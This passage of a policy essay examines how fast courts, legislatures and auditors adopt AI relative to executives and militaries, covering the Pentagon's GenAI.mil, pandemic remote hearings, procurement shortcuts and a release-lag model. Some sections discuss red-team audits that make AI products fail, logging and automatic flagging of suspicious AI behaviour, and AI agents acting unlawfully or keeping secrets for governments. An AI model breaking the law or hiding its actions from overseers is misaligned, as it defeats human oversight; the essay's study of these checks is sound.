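Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran a similar trial with about 100 students. Their paper, *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, reports that students who used AI to bring together legal sources did 50% to 70% better on that task and finished sooner. They also did better on the next task, in which nobody could use AI, perhaps because they began it with a firmer understanding of the law. But when everyone used AI to revise a memo, some of the strongest memos got worse.

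The gain was larger for auditors of AI systems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI products fail, with and without an AI assistant. Their success rate rose from 4.0% without the assistant to 14.2% with it. Most of the increase came from better attempts, since 32 of the 71 made the same number either way. A regulator could test a company's product this way if the company or the law allowed it.

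Evidence from professional auditors is weaker because it consists of their opinions. Jette Fabian and Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel surveyed experienced auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany, according to University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026). Their study, *Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, concerns a tool that checks whether a company's management report contains what the rules require. The auditors thought the tool made their work faster and more effective, though less so for complex issues that call for judgement. A claim that meets every rule but is still misleading would be one such issue.

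Better analysis doesn't imply that AI should also make the decision. The law professor Eric Posner compared AI models with human judges and found that the models applied the rules without a mistake. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner sees this as a possible weakness, because law students are just as rigid and few people would want them as judges.

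### Slower than whom?

An institution's delay matters mainly in comparison with the party it checks. Suppose an audit office runs 24 months behind the newest models. If the ministry it audits is also 24 months behind, neither has an advantage. If the ministry cuts its own delay to one month, the auditors are 23 months behind it without having changed anything. On Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, the ministry's AI could then handle tasks longer by a factor of:

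2^(23 / 5.5) ≈ 18

Auditors don't always need AI as capable as the ministry's. Checking a payment against a contract can be much easier than hiding a fraud across a hundred contracts, and auditors can demand documents and question officials where the law allows. But a ministry that works faster also creates more to check. Pentagon officials have reportedly boasted of using AI to write reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If a department can produce a 100-page report in an hour and an aide takes a day to read it properly, the department can meet its duty to report while leaving Congress less able to understand what the department is doing.

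### Does AI favour the executive?

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of courts and legislatures unless policy prevents it. The three legal scholars published this hypothesis in May as part of a research agenda and don't claim to have proved it.

They give two main reasons. The first is that the executive is unified. A president can order a whole department to use AI, while members of Congress have competing interests and often put their party before the institution. The second is that the executive has far more tasks to automate. A legislature might use AI to write bills and examine spending, but an executive can use it to collect taxes, run prisons, watch borders and fight wars.

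Data centres and model weights are easier for a leader to control than the staff of a large organisation, who have different motives and values. AI agents could also break the law too quickly for a court to stop them, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to speed up AI adoption in branches other than the executive, especially the judiciary, without damaging what makes a good judge. They call this "differential acceleration". They also ask whether the executive's AI systems could report to congressional committees in real time or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. The first idea would improve the other branches' tools and the second would reduce how much they have to do themselves, but neither would resolve disagreements within Congress about what it wants.

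### Fast armies and slow departments

The US military provides the best evidence for the hypothesis. The Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). When the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

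The exact figures are uncertain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number from the same month, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million people ever having used the platform. And 500,000 is only about 17% of personnel, so most are not heavy users. But no court system or legislature uses AI on this scale. Personnel created hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the first six months, according to the Department of War, while US Senate staff were still waiting for permission to use any.

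The speed came from orders at the top. In a strategy memo on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to get new models to users within 30 days of public release. It also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Anyone in the department who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A chief justice couldn't give judges such orders, and nobody could give them to every member of a parliament.

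Parts of the executive branch may also get models earlier. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says a recent executive order will give parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

AI companies adopt AI even faster, since they use their own models before anyone else can buy them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If a regulator took two years to approve a tool, the company it oversees would have used several generations of models to build the next ones in that time.

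However, much of the executive is slow, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept. Caputo gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. Civilian agencies face the same budget and contract rules that can delay an inspector general by more than two years.

Even the Pentagon, which has a 30-day target for new models, took nearly nine months to add a second AI supplier to GenAI.mil. It said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join Google's Gemini there. In June, OpenAI expected the launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing.

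The Pentagon never added Claude to its generative AI portal because of a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products removed from national security systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about six months later, a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". The court could restrain the fastest adopter in government because it had jurisdiction and a company was willing to sue. But six months is a long delay if the dispute is about something AI agents can do in an afternoon.

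The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for the military, which has money, a chain of command and a habit of secrecy. It is weaker for civilian departments, which aren't clearly ahead of Congress. That is only partly reassuring, because the military moves fastest and has most of the force and secrecy that make abuses most dangerous.

### Oversight between branches

Forethought's 2026 proposals concentrate on getting evidence out of the executive. They would have Congress:

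- require the government to log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records
- have software flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance
- protect whistleblowers in national security, especially those who speak to Congress
- give GAO more capacity to examine AI in national security
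- bring more AI into legislatures and courts, through training, custom tools and technical fellowships

Only the last of these is mainly about adopting AI. The first three would help overseers learn of an abuse and obtain the evidence, which took 150 of the 380 days in the committee example. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. But government contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining any data, so the only copy of the records may belong to the department under investigation.

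Caputo similarly proposes a file on each AI system that civilian agencies use in official decisions. The file would record the system's purpose, its test results and the version used. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

Forethought thinks its proposals are realistic because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and could add the proposals to them. It accepts that some rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers those that would slow it only slightly.

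Timing matters because safeguards are easier to build in at the start. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which one government adopts AI in its administration and a later one inherits it. An autocratic successor weighs the gains from abusing the system against the chance that the abuse will be detected and reversed. That chance depends on safeguards already in place, such as access controls and having different people evaluate the system and run it. If the model is right, a legislature needs to write its rules before the executive finishes adopting AI, even if the legislature's own staff are years from using AI well.

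### The value of slowness

Some people think institutions that check power should be slow. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other. A court or newspaper works partly because the people inside it learn from one another and argue before it acts. Paul Horwitz explains in a review for the law journal Jotwell that Hartzog and Silbey value the points in a process where someone can reflect, object and perhaps change the outcome. If a machine skips those points, the institution may produce the same documents but lose its ability to correct itself, and the public may lose its reason to accept the institution's decisions.

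Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied by asking what AI was being compared with. Courts and newspapers already have serious flaws, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect AI and no help at all. Perlman would weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI separately.

AI probably helps with some parts of a check more than others. Slow deliberation gives a minister time to answer an accusation and a judge time to doubt a first impression. Reading 60,000 log entries by hand doesn't protect anyone's rights in that way, though a clerk may learn something from it. A committee that saves 90 days on reading could spend 30 of them on extra hearings and still finish two months early. The Minnesota trial fits this distinction, since AI helped students understand their sources but sometimes spoiled a good argument. The two faulty federal court orders of 2025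 skipped the usual review, which shows the risk of saving time at that step.

A legislature could also slow down the executive instead of speeding up the courts. For example, it could require 14 days' notice before an automated system stops anyone's benefits, which would give a judge time to intervene. Such a delay would do little against a secret operation or in an emergency, when executives are most likely to claim they can't wait.

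### Depending on the vendor

An institution that relies on a company's AI may find it harder to oversee that company, because it has one more reason to stay on good terms with it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). There is no sign that this affected the findings, some of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

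A vendor might also see what investigators are asking, or it might withdraw a model, which has happened to one parliament. Even the Pentagon, which has far more bargaining power than a parliament, says it wants to avoid being locked in to any AI vendor.

Using a competitor's model or an open-weight one reduces this dependence. Checking important findings with two unrelated models would reveal some errors, though models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Neither measure helps with access. Even if METR had done all its data analysis on an open model, Anthropic would still have controlled the redactions.

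### Officials who refuse

Human officials are themselves a check because they can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that became public because people inside the US government spoke up, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prosecution under the next president. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that governments will, by default, build AI that obeys orders and keeps secrets.

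People are an unreliable check. Soldiers carried out the massacre at My Lai, and others had to expose it. "Law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law even when a user tells it not to, could replace them. It might be more dependable than a frightened official, at least in clear cases. But someone has to decide what the law requires, and the executive may want to be the one who decides. Under the January memo, the Defense Department was to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts and use models without company restrictions on lawful military work. In the dispute with Anthropic, the department's own leaders wanted to judge which purposes were lawful.

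This is an objection to automating the executive, and it applies much less to AI in courts, parliaments and newsrooms. Automating the executive makes their work more urgent, because if a department replaces 1,000 officials with AI agents, Congress and the press lose 1,000 people who might have warned them. Logs could make up for some of that loss, but only if someone outside the department has the right to read them.

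## Can the delay be cut quickly in an emergency?

An emergency can cut the delay to a few weeks if the institution already has most of what it needs. When covid-19 closed public buildings in spring 2020, several courts and parliaments moved online within about a month. The video tools they used had been on sale for years, and some of these institutions already had the contracts and software. AI would be harder to adopt in a hurry, particularly for an institution that the government was trying to weaken.

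### Courts in spring 2020

The governor of Texas declared a disaster on 13 March 2020. Within four hours, the state's two highest courts issued an emergency order that let judges hold hearings by video without the parties' consent. David Slayton, who ran the Texas Office of Court Administration, says in the Texas Observer's *How Texas Courts Went Virtual* that his office bought 3,000 Zoom licences, enough for every judge in the state, and trained the judges. The office counts 24 March as "Day One". It said judges who asked for an account could expect it in three or four business days.

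In April, judges used these licences to hold more than 10,000 remote hearings in two weeks (Texas Bar Blog, *Texas courts held over 10,000 remote hearings in past 2 weeks*, 2020). The total reached one million the following February (Texas Judiciary, 2021).

Texas judges are as independent as the judges who have been slow to take up AI, but in 2020 they had a strong reason to accept online hearings. Slayton says they could hold a hearing online the next week or wait months, perhaps years, to get people back into a courtroom. Judges today don't face the same pressure to use AI, because their courts can stay open without it.

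In England and Wales, about a third of courtrooms and hearing rooms had teleconferencing accounts before the pandemic, and all of them had access by the end of March. HMCTS's *Using remote hearings to maintain justice during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), by the chief executive of the service that runs the courts, describes the expansion. Emergency legislation also widened the use of video and audio. Over about three weeks, daily video hearings rose from 136 to 1,080 and audio hearings from 81 to 1,846, according to Law360's *Hundreds Of Cases A Day Go Online In UK Amid Pandemic* (2020). Together that is an increase by a factor of:

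(1,080 + 1,846) / (136 + 81) ≈ 13.5

According to the law firm Wiggin, HMCTS warned that it could not verify its early figures. Only 10% of hearings in late April took place in person, but The Transparency Project notes that the total number of hearings was low, so remote hearings replaced only part of the courts' normal work. Still, the courts expanded remote hearings far faster than they have done anything with AI. Judges waited 28 months after ChatGPT's launch for a secure chatbot.

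The courts used Cloud Video Platform because the video service that HMCTS had been building for them was not ready for large numbers of hearings. Cloud Video Platform was an off-the-shelf product for which HMCTS already had a contract (Clark, 2021, *Evaluation of remote hearings during the COVID 19 pandemic*). HMCTS only had to add audio recording and a page for joining the hearing.

### Parliaments in spring 2020

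The table shows how many days passed between a declared emergency and the first remote work. The starting events differ, and the British figures include an Easter recess.

| Institution | Emergency | First remote work | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas courts | State disaster, 13 March | "Day One", 24 March | 11 |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | World Health Organization declares a pandemic, 11 March | First online vote, 25 March | 14 |
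| House of Lords | National lockdown, 23 March | Virtual proceedings, 21 April | 29 |
| House of Commons | National lockdown, 23 March | Hybrid proceedings, 22 April | 30 |

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, changed its rules on 17 March 2020 and voted online eight days later. By 9 April it had held ten virtual sessions and passed 15 pieces of legislation and a constitutional amendment. Average attendance was about 98%, compared with 87% in person, according to DemocracySpot's *Virtual Parliaments in Times of Coronavirus* (2020).

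Brazil's Chamber of Deputies started with Infoleg, an app its members already used to follow bills. The Chamber's own developers added buttons for registering attendance and voting. The Chamber's *Virtual Plenary Strategy and Architecture* explains that the votes went straight to its databases, while Zoom carried only the sound and pictures, which were public anyway. The purchase was much easier because the Chamber did not have to trust a new supplier with the votes. It chose Zoom because the service could hold more than 500 people and be running within a week.

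Spain's lower house also had an early advantage because, according to *Virtual Members*, it already had an app that let members vote when they were ill or on maternity leave.

The British parliament had to do more from scratch because its emergency plans did not cover social distancing. The Commons introduced remote voting on 12 May, 50 days after the lockdown began. The Lords held debates online from 21 April but had no remote voting until 15 June, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and Parliament* (2021).

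These were among the faster parliaments. By June 2020, only 17% of parliaments were working in a virtual or hybrid form, while 36% were holding reduced meetings and 14% were not sitting at all (IPU, 2020). By the end of the year, 65% of the parliaments surveyed had held a virtual or hybrid committee meeting, but only 33% had held a full sitting that way (IPU, 2021). Differences in speed were not always due to technical skill. Estonia has one of the world's most digital governments, but its rules prohibited parliament from sitting remotely.

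### What the speed cost

HMCTS had no time to test the new hearings, introduce them in phases and evaluate them properly, as it normally would have. In its later surveys, 30% of members of the public who attended by video had technical problems, and 26% of judges had them in more than half their remote hearings. Reporters struggled to get into remote hearings at first, which weakened the press as a check on the courts, though access improved. In one case, a lawyer stepped out of a hearing to speak privately with the prosecution by phone. The lawyer believed the meeting's administrator had muted them both, but the open court heard the conversation.

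People who attended hearings remotely were more often satisfied with the experience (63%) than those who attended in person (56%). This comparison is weak because most criminal cases stayed in the courtroom while most family and benefits cases moved online.

Ostrom, Douglas and colleagues (2021) found in *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts* that remote hearings took 34% longer than in-person ones. They had 52 judges record their time for three weeks in April 2021. The judges blamed technical trouble and badly prepared parties, but they also attributed some of the extra time to better attendance, which meant that fewer people lost by default.

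For parliaments, the more serious problem was weaker scrutiny. The Lords committee concluded that the House had become less effective at holding the government to account, chiefly because members could no longer intervene spontaneously in debates. Backbenchers sometimes had only one or two minutes to speak. Select committees, which question witnesses in a more orderly way, worked well online.

The Brazilian Report (2020) found that Brazil's lower house voted on 59 bills between April and June 2020, up from 32 a year earlier. But the rule change that created virtual sessions also suspended committee meetings and, for bills with broad support from party leaders, removed the right to request a postponement. The house was passing laws faster partly because members had fewer chances to object. An institution can therefore hold more votes or hearings while becoming a weaker check.

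Most of the emergency use of remote hearings did not last. Texas judges held about 108,000 Zoom hearings a month in 2020 but about 11,000 a month in 2023, according to The Texas Lawbook. Remote hearings are still far more common than before the pandemic.

### What made it possible

Adoption lag starts when a tool becomes available, not when an emergency begins. English criminal courts had used video links for many years before 2020, and any court could have bought a commercial video service. The pandemic ended a delay that had already lasted years, so it is weak evidence that an institution could adopt a new type of tool within weeks of its release.

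Mature tools mattered most. Millions of people already knew how to join a video call, so training could be short. Existing contracts and in-house developers removed much of the purchasing work, and institutions that still had to buy something bought standard products. Leaders suspended the rules that stood in the way. Almost everyone agreed there was an emergency, and the usual way of working had become impossible.

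AI has some of these advantages now. General chatbots are mature enough that many judges, officials and journalists already use them, and approved products exist. But AI failures are harder to notice than those of video calls. A judge can stop the hearing if a witness freezes on the screen, whereas nothing looks wrong when a model overlooks the one incriminating payment in 10,000. An institution that skips testing to save time may not discover the mistake until after it has acted on the result.

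### When the institution is under attack

In 2020, governments mostly wanted courts and parliaments to keep working, and often helped them. The Texas courts issued their order after the governor had declared a disaster. An executive dismantling the checks on its own power would have no reason to declare this an emergency. Courts and legislatures would first have to agree among themselves that it was one, perhaps while the government denied it and some of their own members supported the government.

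Suspending rules could also be harder. The House of Commons' temporary remote arrangements lapsed on 20 May 2020 when the government chose not to renew them (House of Commons Procedure Committee, *Procedure under coronavirus restrictions*, 2020). On 2 June the House met in person to decide how it would work from then on. An expert witness later told a House of Commons committee that meeting in person had initially excluded some members from the vote. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, thought the outcome might shift power towards the executive. Although this was a dispute about working practices during the pandemic and not an attempted coup, a government with ordinary control over parliamentary business was able to remove a tool that some members needed to vote.

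Brazil is a more hopeful case, because its president and Congress were already in open conflict. DemocracySpot suggests that the Chamber may have moved quickly partly to prevent the executive from overreaching. It could move quickly because it controlled its own rules, developers and voting system. But each member had to register a phone on the Chamber's internal network before voting with it. If soldiers had closed the building before members registered, those members could not have voted through the app.

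DemocracySpot also raises the question of whether a virtual parliament could keep working after a government shut its building. Estonia stores critical government systems on servers in Luxembourg so they can survive the loss of its territory. A parliament could do the same with an AI system and its records, but it would have to arrange this before the crisis.

An emergency rollout also depends on willing suppliers. Video companies had good reason to serve courts and parliaments in 2020, but an AI company might hesitate if a government threatened its contracts. An institution could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model in-house, but only if it had bought the machines and trained somebody to run them before the crisis.

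### Shortcuts for buying AI

The US government now has several ways to get AI faster than through an ordinary new contract, which can take up to two years to award. In April 2025 GSA, the government's central buyer, launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates prices and terms for all agencies. GAO reports that OneGov had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by August. An agency can use these terms instead of negotiating its own.

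In the same month, GSA opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies. This can help an agency start experimenting sooner, and it lets the agency compare models before committing to a supplier.

Both programmes are recent, and it is unclear how many months they save. GAO considers it too soon to tell which ways of buying AI will work best. GSA took four months from OneGov's launch to negotiate its first big AI agreements, which was quick by government standards, but that doesn't show how soon an inspector could start using the tools.

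Central deals also give the executive more control. The Trump administration's order to drop Anthropic, for instance, came only months after the company joined OneGov. OneGov and USAi are probably good for examining a department's routine spending, but they are poorly suited to investigating the White House.

Special contracting authority is sometimes even faster, but Congress has given it only to certain agencies. The Defense Department has made agreements outside the standard rules, and the Air Force used a nonprofit intermediary, the Wright Brothers Institute, to support work on its own chatbot. The institutions that might need to check the military don't necessarily have the same freedom. Special authority also doesn't remove every delay, since the Pentagon still waited a long time for ChatGPT.

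The fastest shortcut is for staff to use their own AI tools, which takes minutes and which many people in parliaments already do. People also improvised in 2020, when some lawyers sent clients WhatsApp messages during remote hearings because they could no longer whisper to them. In a crisis, a committee clerk could reasonably use a personal chatbot account to compare a published decree with the constitution. But confidential documents, which are often the ones that matter most, would still be off limits.

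### The danger of a late rush

In her April 2025 case for faster AI adoption by the US government, Vaintrob argued that slow adoption now may lead to reckless adoption later. An agency that waits may have to do everything at once after a crisis or a sudden political demand, with less time for security and testing. Starting early lets it train experts, test systems on minor tasks and correct its mistakes.

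She also expects a rush to be more dangerous the later it happens. AI development may be concentrated in fewer companies by then, which would weaken the government's bargaining power. The systems will be more capable and act more independently, so mistakes could do more damage. And an agency that has fallen far behind its suppliers will be worse at supervising them.

In 2020, HMCTS skipped its normal testing and Brazil benefited from years of earlier work, which supports part of this argument. But the courts that rushed into video hearings did not suffer a disaster, so a late rush is not always reckless. The danger depends on what the tool does. A poor video link delays a hearing, while a badly tested AI agent with access to a court's files could delete or leak them.

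Vaintrob accepts that early adoption has its own risks. Officials who get used to AI may stop worrying about its dangers, or want to automate more than the government can safely manage. She therefore prefers measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff. She also wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

In case the government stays slow, she proposes preparing help outside it:

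- standby teams of AI experts who could join agencies quickly, for example under an existing law on temporary transfers of staff
- standard procedures and toolkits for adopting AI quickly but as safely as possible
- tools that agencies could deploy at short notice, with systems to test and monitor them
- continuous testing of leading AI products, so that officials buying in a hurry know which ones to trust
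- training programmes for officials

The obvious objection, which the LessWrong reader raised, is that somebody must still approve outside tools, pay for them and learn to use them, and in a crisis the people who do this are busy. The experts may need security clearance too. Suppose a parliament has 60 days to challenge an emergency decree. If it takes 10 days to vet the experts, 30 to approve their software and 10 to train the staff, then:

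60 − (10 + 30 + 10) = 10 days

Only ten days are left for the work, even though each of these steps is much faster than usual. If the parliament had completed all three steps the year before, it could use nearly all 60 days for the work.

Vaintrob's own essay supports much of the objection. She writes that the government has to build capacity in advance, and that training staff and updating sensitive systems take time even when purchasing is quick. So her proposals are most useful if the institution takes part before the crisis. A standby team could hold an annual exercise with a parliament's staff, using software that the parliament's security office has already approved and old documents whose contents are known. The staff would see where the model makes mistakes, and the team would learn which records it can't open.

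This preparation has to be renewed regularly. A model approved for last year's exercise would be a year old when the emergency came, and some of the people trained on it would have left. The older model would still be far more useful than a newer one that nobody had permission to use.

Who can call in the team also matters. Vaintrob wrote mainly about federal agencies, whose leaders answer to the president. If the president's conduct were the emergency, those leaders might refuse the team's help or use it on the president's behalf. A court or legislature would need its own agreement with the experts, its own money to pay them and a rule that let it call them in without the executive's consent.

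## Which delay is longer, the wait for models or the wait for institutions?

An institution starting from nothing can take several times longer to arrange the contract, security authorisation and training than it would wait for an open-weight model. If it has already done this work, the wait for the model is usually longer. Faster open releases therefore help prepared institutions much more than unprepared ones, which benefit very little.

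### Three delays

Three delays separate the public release of a closed frontier model from an institution's routine use of an equally capable open one:

- R, the release lag, is the time until an equal open-weight model comes out.
- P, the preparation, is the time needed to get a contract and security authorisation and train the staff.
- S, the switch, is the time needed to test a new model and move a working system onto it.

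An institution prepares once, but has to switch every time it adopts a new model. If it starts preparing only when the open model comes out, it waits R + P + S. If it has already prepared, perhaps with an older model, it waits R + S.

Suppose R is 4 months, P is 24 and S is 1:

Preparation starts on release: 4 + 24 + 1 = 29 months

Preparation already done: 4 + 1 = 5 months

If open models caught up in half the time, R would be 2 months, and the total wait would fall to 27 months for the unprepared institution and 3 months for the prepared one. Each would save two months, which is 7% of the unprepared institution's original wait and 40% of the prepared one's. Preparing in advance saves 24 months, more than any reduction in R could. If an equal open model came out on the same day as the closed one, the unprepared institution would still wait 25 months.

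R is Epoch AI's average for early 2026. P is the upper figure that US officials gave for awarding a contract. Many contracts take far less time, but P includes no extra time for training. S is an assumption.

### Other values

The table changes one delay at a time. The last two columns give the share of the wait that halving R would save.

| Case | R | P | S | Unprepared wait | Prepared wait | Saved if unprepared | Saved if prepared |
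|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 24 | 1 | 29 | 5 | 7% | 40% |
| Five-month contract | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Budget request first, then a two-year contract | 4 | 42 | 1 | 47 | 5 | 4% | 40% |
| Open models catch up quickly | 2 | 24 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 4% | 33% |
| Longest gap on private tests | 10 | 24 | 1 | 35 | 11 | 14% | 45% |
| Security team reviews each new model for eight months | 4 | 24 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 6% | 17% |

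Preparation (P) remains the longest delay in every row, but only by a small margin when the contract takes five months. With a release lag (R) of four months and S at one month, the release lag makes up most of an unprepared institution's wait only if preparation takes less than three months. A newsroom with a company credit card can prepare that quickly, as can an agency that orders an approved product through an existing contract.

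The last row shows that preparation helps much less if switching is slow. An office with a contract and trained staff still waits a year if it needs eight months to approve each new model, and its own approval process causes most of that wait. FedRAMP's new rules for adding models matter because they can shorten S.

An institution can also start preparing before the open model comes out. If it starts on the day the closed model goes on sale, R and P run at the same time and only the longer one counts:

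24 + 1 = 25 months

In this case, halving R saves no time. The open model would come out two months earlier, but the contract would still take two years.

How often an institution switches models also affects the delay. Suppose a prepared office switches once a year, each time to an open model that is 4 months behind the frontier when the one-month switch begins. The office's model is 5 months behind when the switch finishes and 17 months behind just before the next switch finishes, so the average is 11 months. Switching every six months would cut the average to 8. That saves three months, more than halving R would save, and the institution can do it without waiting for any AI developer.

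### Buying a closed model on release day

If an institution can buy the closed model on the day it goes on sale, R is zero. The unprepared institution then waits 25 months and the prepared one waits one month. Both save four months, which is 14% of the unprepared institution's original wait and 80% of the prepared one's. An institution with a contract and trained staff therefore gains the most, proportionally, from closed models as well as from fast open releases.

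An audit office could prepare with a closed model, using old documents that are already public, and keep an open model ready for investigations that it cannot entrust to a supplier. Much of the staff training would carry over to the open model, but the office might need a separate contract, because a chatbot subscription doesn't provide the machines needed to run an open model.

R is zero only from the day of public release, so these waits leave out the time when only the developer and its partners could use the model.

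### What two years of delay costs

Months of delay don't show how much capability an institution lacks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-year delay costs:

2 × 14 = 28 points

For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, according to Epoch AI. The same data allow a rough check on the 28 points. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 159.4. An office that adopted that version of GPT-4o when it came out and never replaced it was therefore 30 points behind after 17 months, partly because GPT-4o was no longer the strongest model when the office chose it.

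Eight points was also the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that is almost seven months of progress:

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

This is closer to the six months Epoch found with its stricter rule than to its headline figure of four months. If R were 7 months, the two waits would be 32 and 8 months, so the unprepared institution's wait would hardly change.

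A long preparation doesn't have to leave an institution with an old model, however. If the contract names one particular model, an office that takes 29 months to prepare starts about 34 points behind the frontier. If the contract covers whatever models the supplier offers, the office can start with a much newer one and be about as up to date as an office that prepared years ago. It has still spent more than two years without a tool, and any abuse in that time was harder to detect.

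### When progress speeds up

A two-year delay leaves an institution more than 28 points behind only if progress speeds up. If the index rose by 28 points a year, the same delay would leave the institution 56 points behind, and it would have to cut the delay to 12 months to keep the gap at 28.

Progress may already have sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, but the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. If the whole frontier sped up by those factors, it would advance between 36 and 84 points during a two-year delay. Epoch's 14 points a year may already include some of the speed-up, so the true range could be lower.

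A gap in points matters less for simple, fixed tasks. An auditor who only needs to match invoices to contracts loses little by keeping an older model that does this reliably, unless someone uses a newer model to spread a fraud across so many small payments that the older one misses it.

### Will the gap widen?

In April 2025, Vaintrob predicted that the US government would fall further behind the private sector in AI, partly because of faster AI progress. She also expected companies' advantage to compound, because those that use AI well gain profits and expertise that make the next system easier to adopt. Companies face more pressure to adapt than agencies do, since they can go out of business if they adapt too slowly, and some get new models early. She also thought that the most advanced systems, such as AI agents, might be especially hard to use in government.

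Events since then support her view of agents, which US Senate staff still could not use in September 2026. The government has partly caught up on chatbots, since most large federal agencies now provide them to thousands of employees and security reviews have become much faster. It may therefore be falling behind on the newest tools while catching up on the previous ones. If agents prove much more useful than chatbots for investigations, the overall gap in what each side can do would still widen.

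Vaintrob named three developments that could stop the gap from growing: AI adoption becoming a top national priority, a major plateau in AI progress, or the government taking more direct control of AI development. AI progress had not plateaued by late 2026. The other two developments would mainly help the executive. The Pentagon has already made adoption a priority, and it had a head start, since Vaintrob put its share of federal AI contracts at 70% to 90%. If the government took control of an AI laboratory, the executive might have the best models in the country while judges and legislators waited for theirs. The executive could pull further ahead of the institutions that check it, even as the gap between government and industry closed.

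### AI as normal technology

Others argue that the speed of AI progress matters less than it seems, because organisations change slowly whatever the models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting the products, each with its own speed limit. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

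Narayanan and Kapoor think P is the longest of the three delays for almost everybody. They expect this to remain true even if models improve very quickly, so a new model's performance neither supports nor refutes their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they split adoption into two parts. People learn to use a tool slowly but fairly predictably. Changes to an organisation's structure or to the law are much less predictable, because many people have to agree on them. For example, US air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

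Access to AI does not guarantee adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Journalists and parliaments also adopted AI for transcription well before they used it to check claims.

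Products have changed since both examples. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, switches to a thinking model automatically, which Narayanan and Kapoor say dramatically increased the use of thinking models. A better product can therefore remove part of the delay without anyone changing how they work, but a Senate office would still need permission to use an agent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), as they launched a research organisation to study what holds back AI's effects. They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also criticise people who identify an obstacle and stop there. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would then ask whether trials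 can be made faster without making them less safe.

Part of the two years in P also protects the public, such as the time spent checking that a supplier can keep sealed evidence secret, but the time each agency spends negotiating the same contract terms from scratch protects nobody. An institution that treats all 24 months as fixed will overestimate its wait, though cutting them all could leave it with a tool it can't defend in court.

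### How long earlier technologies took

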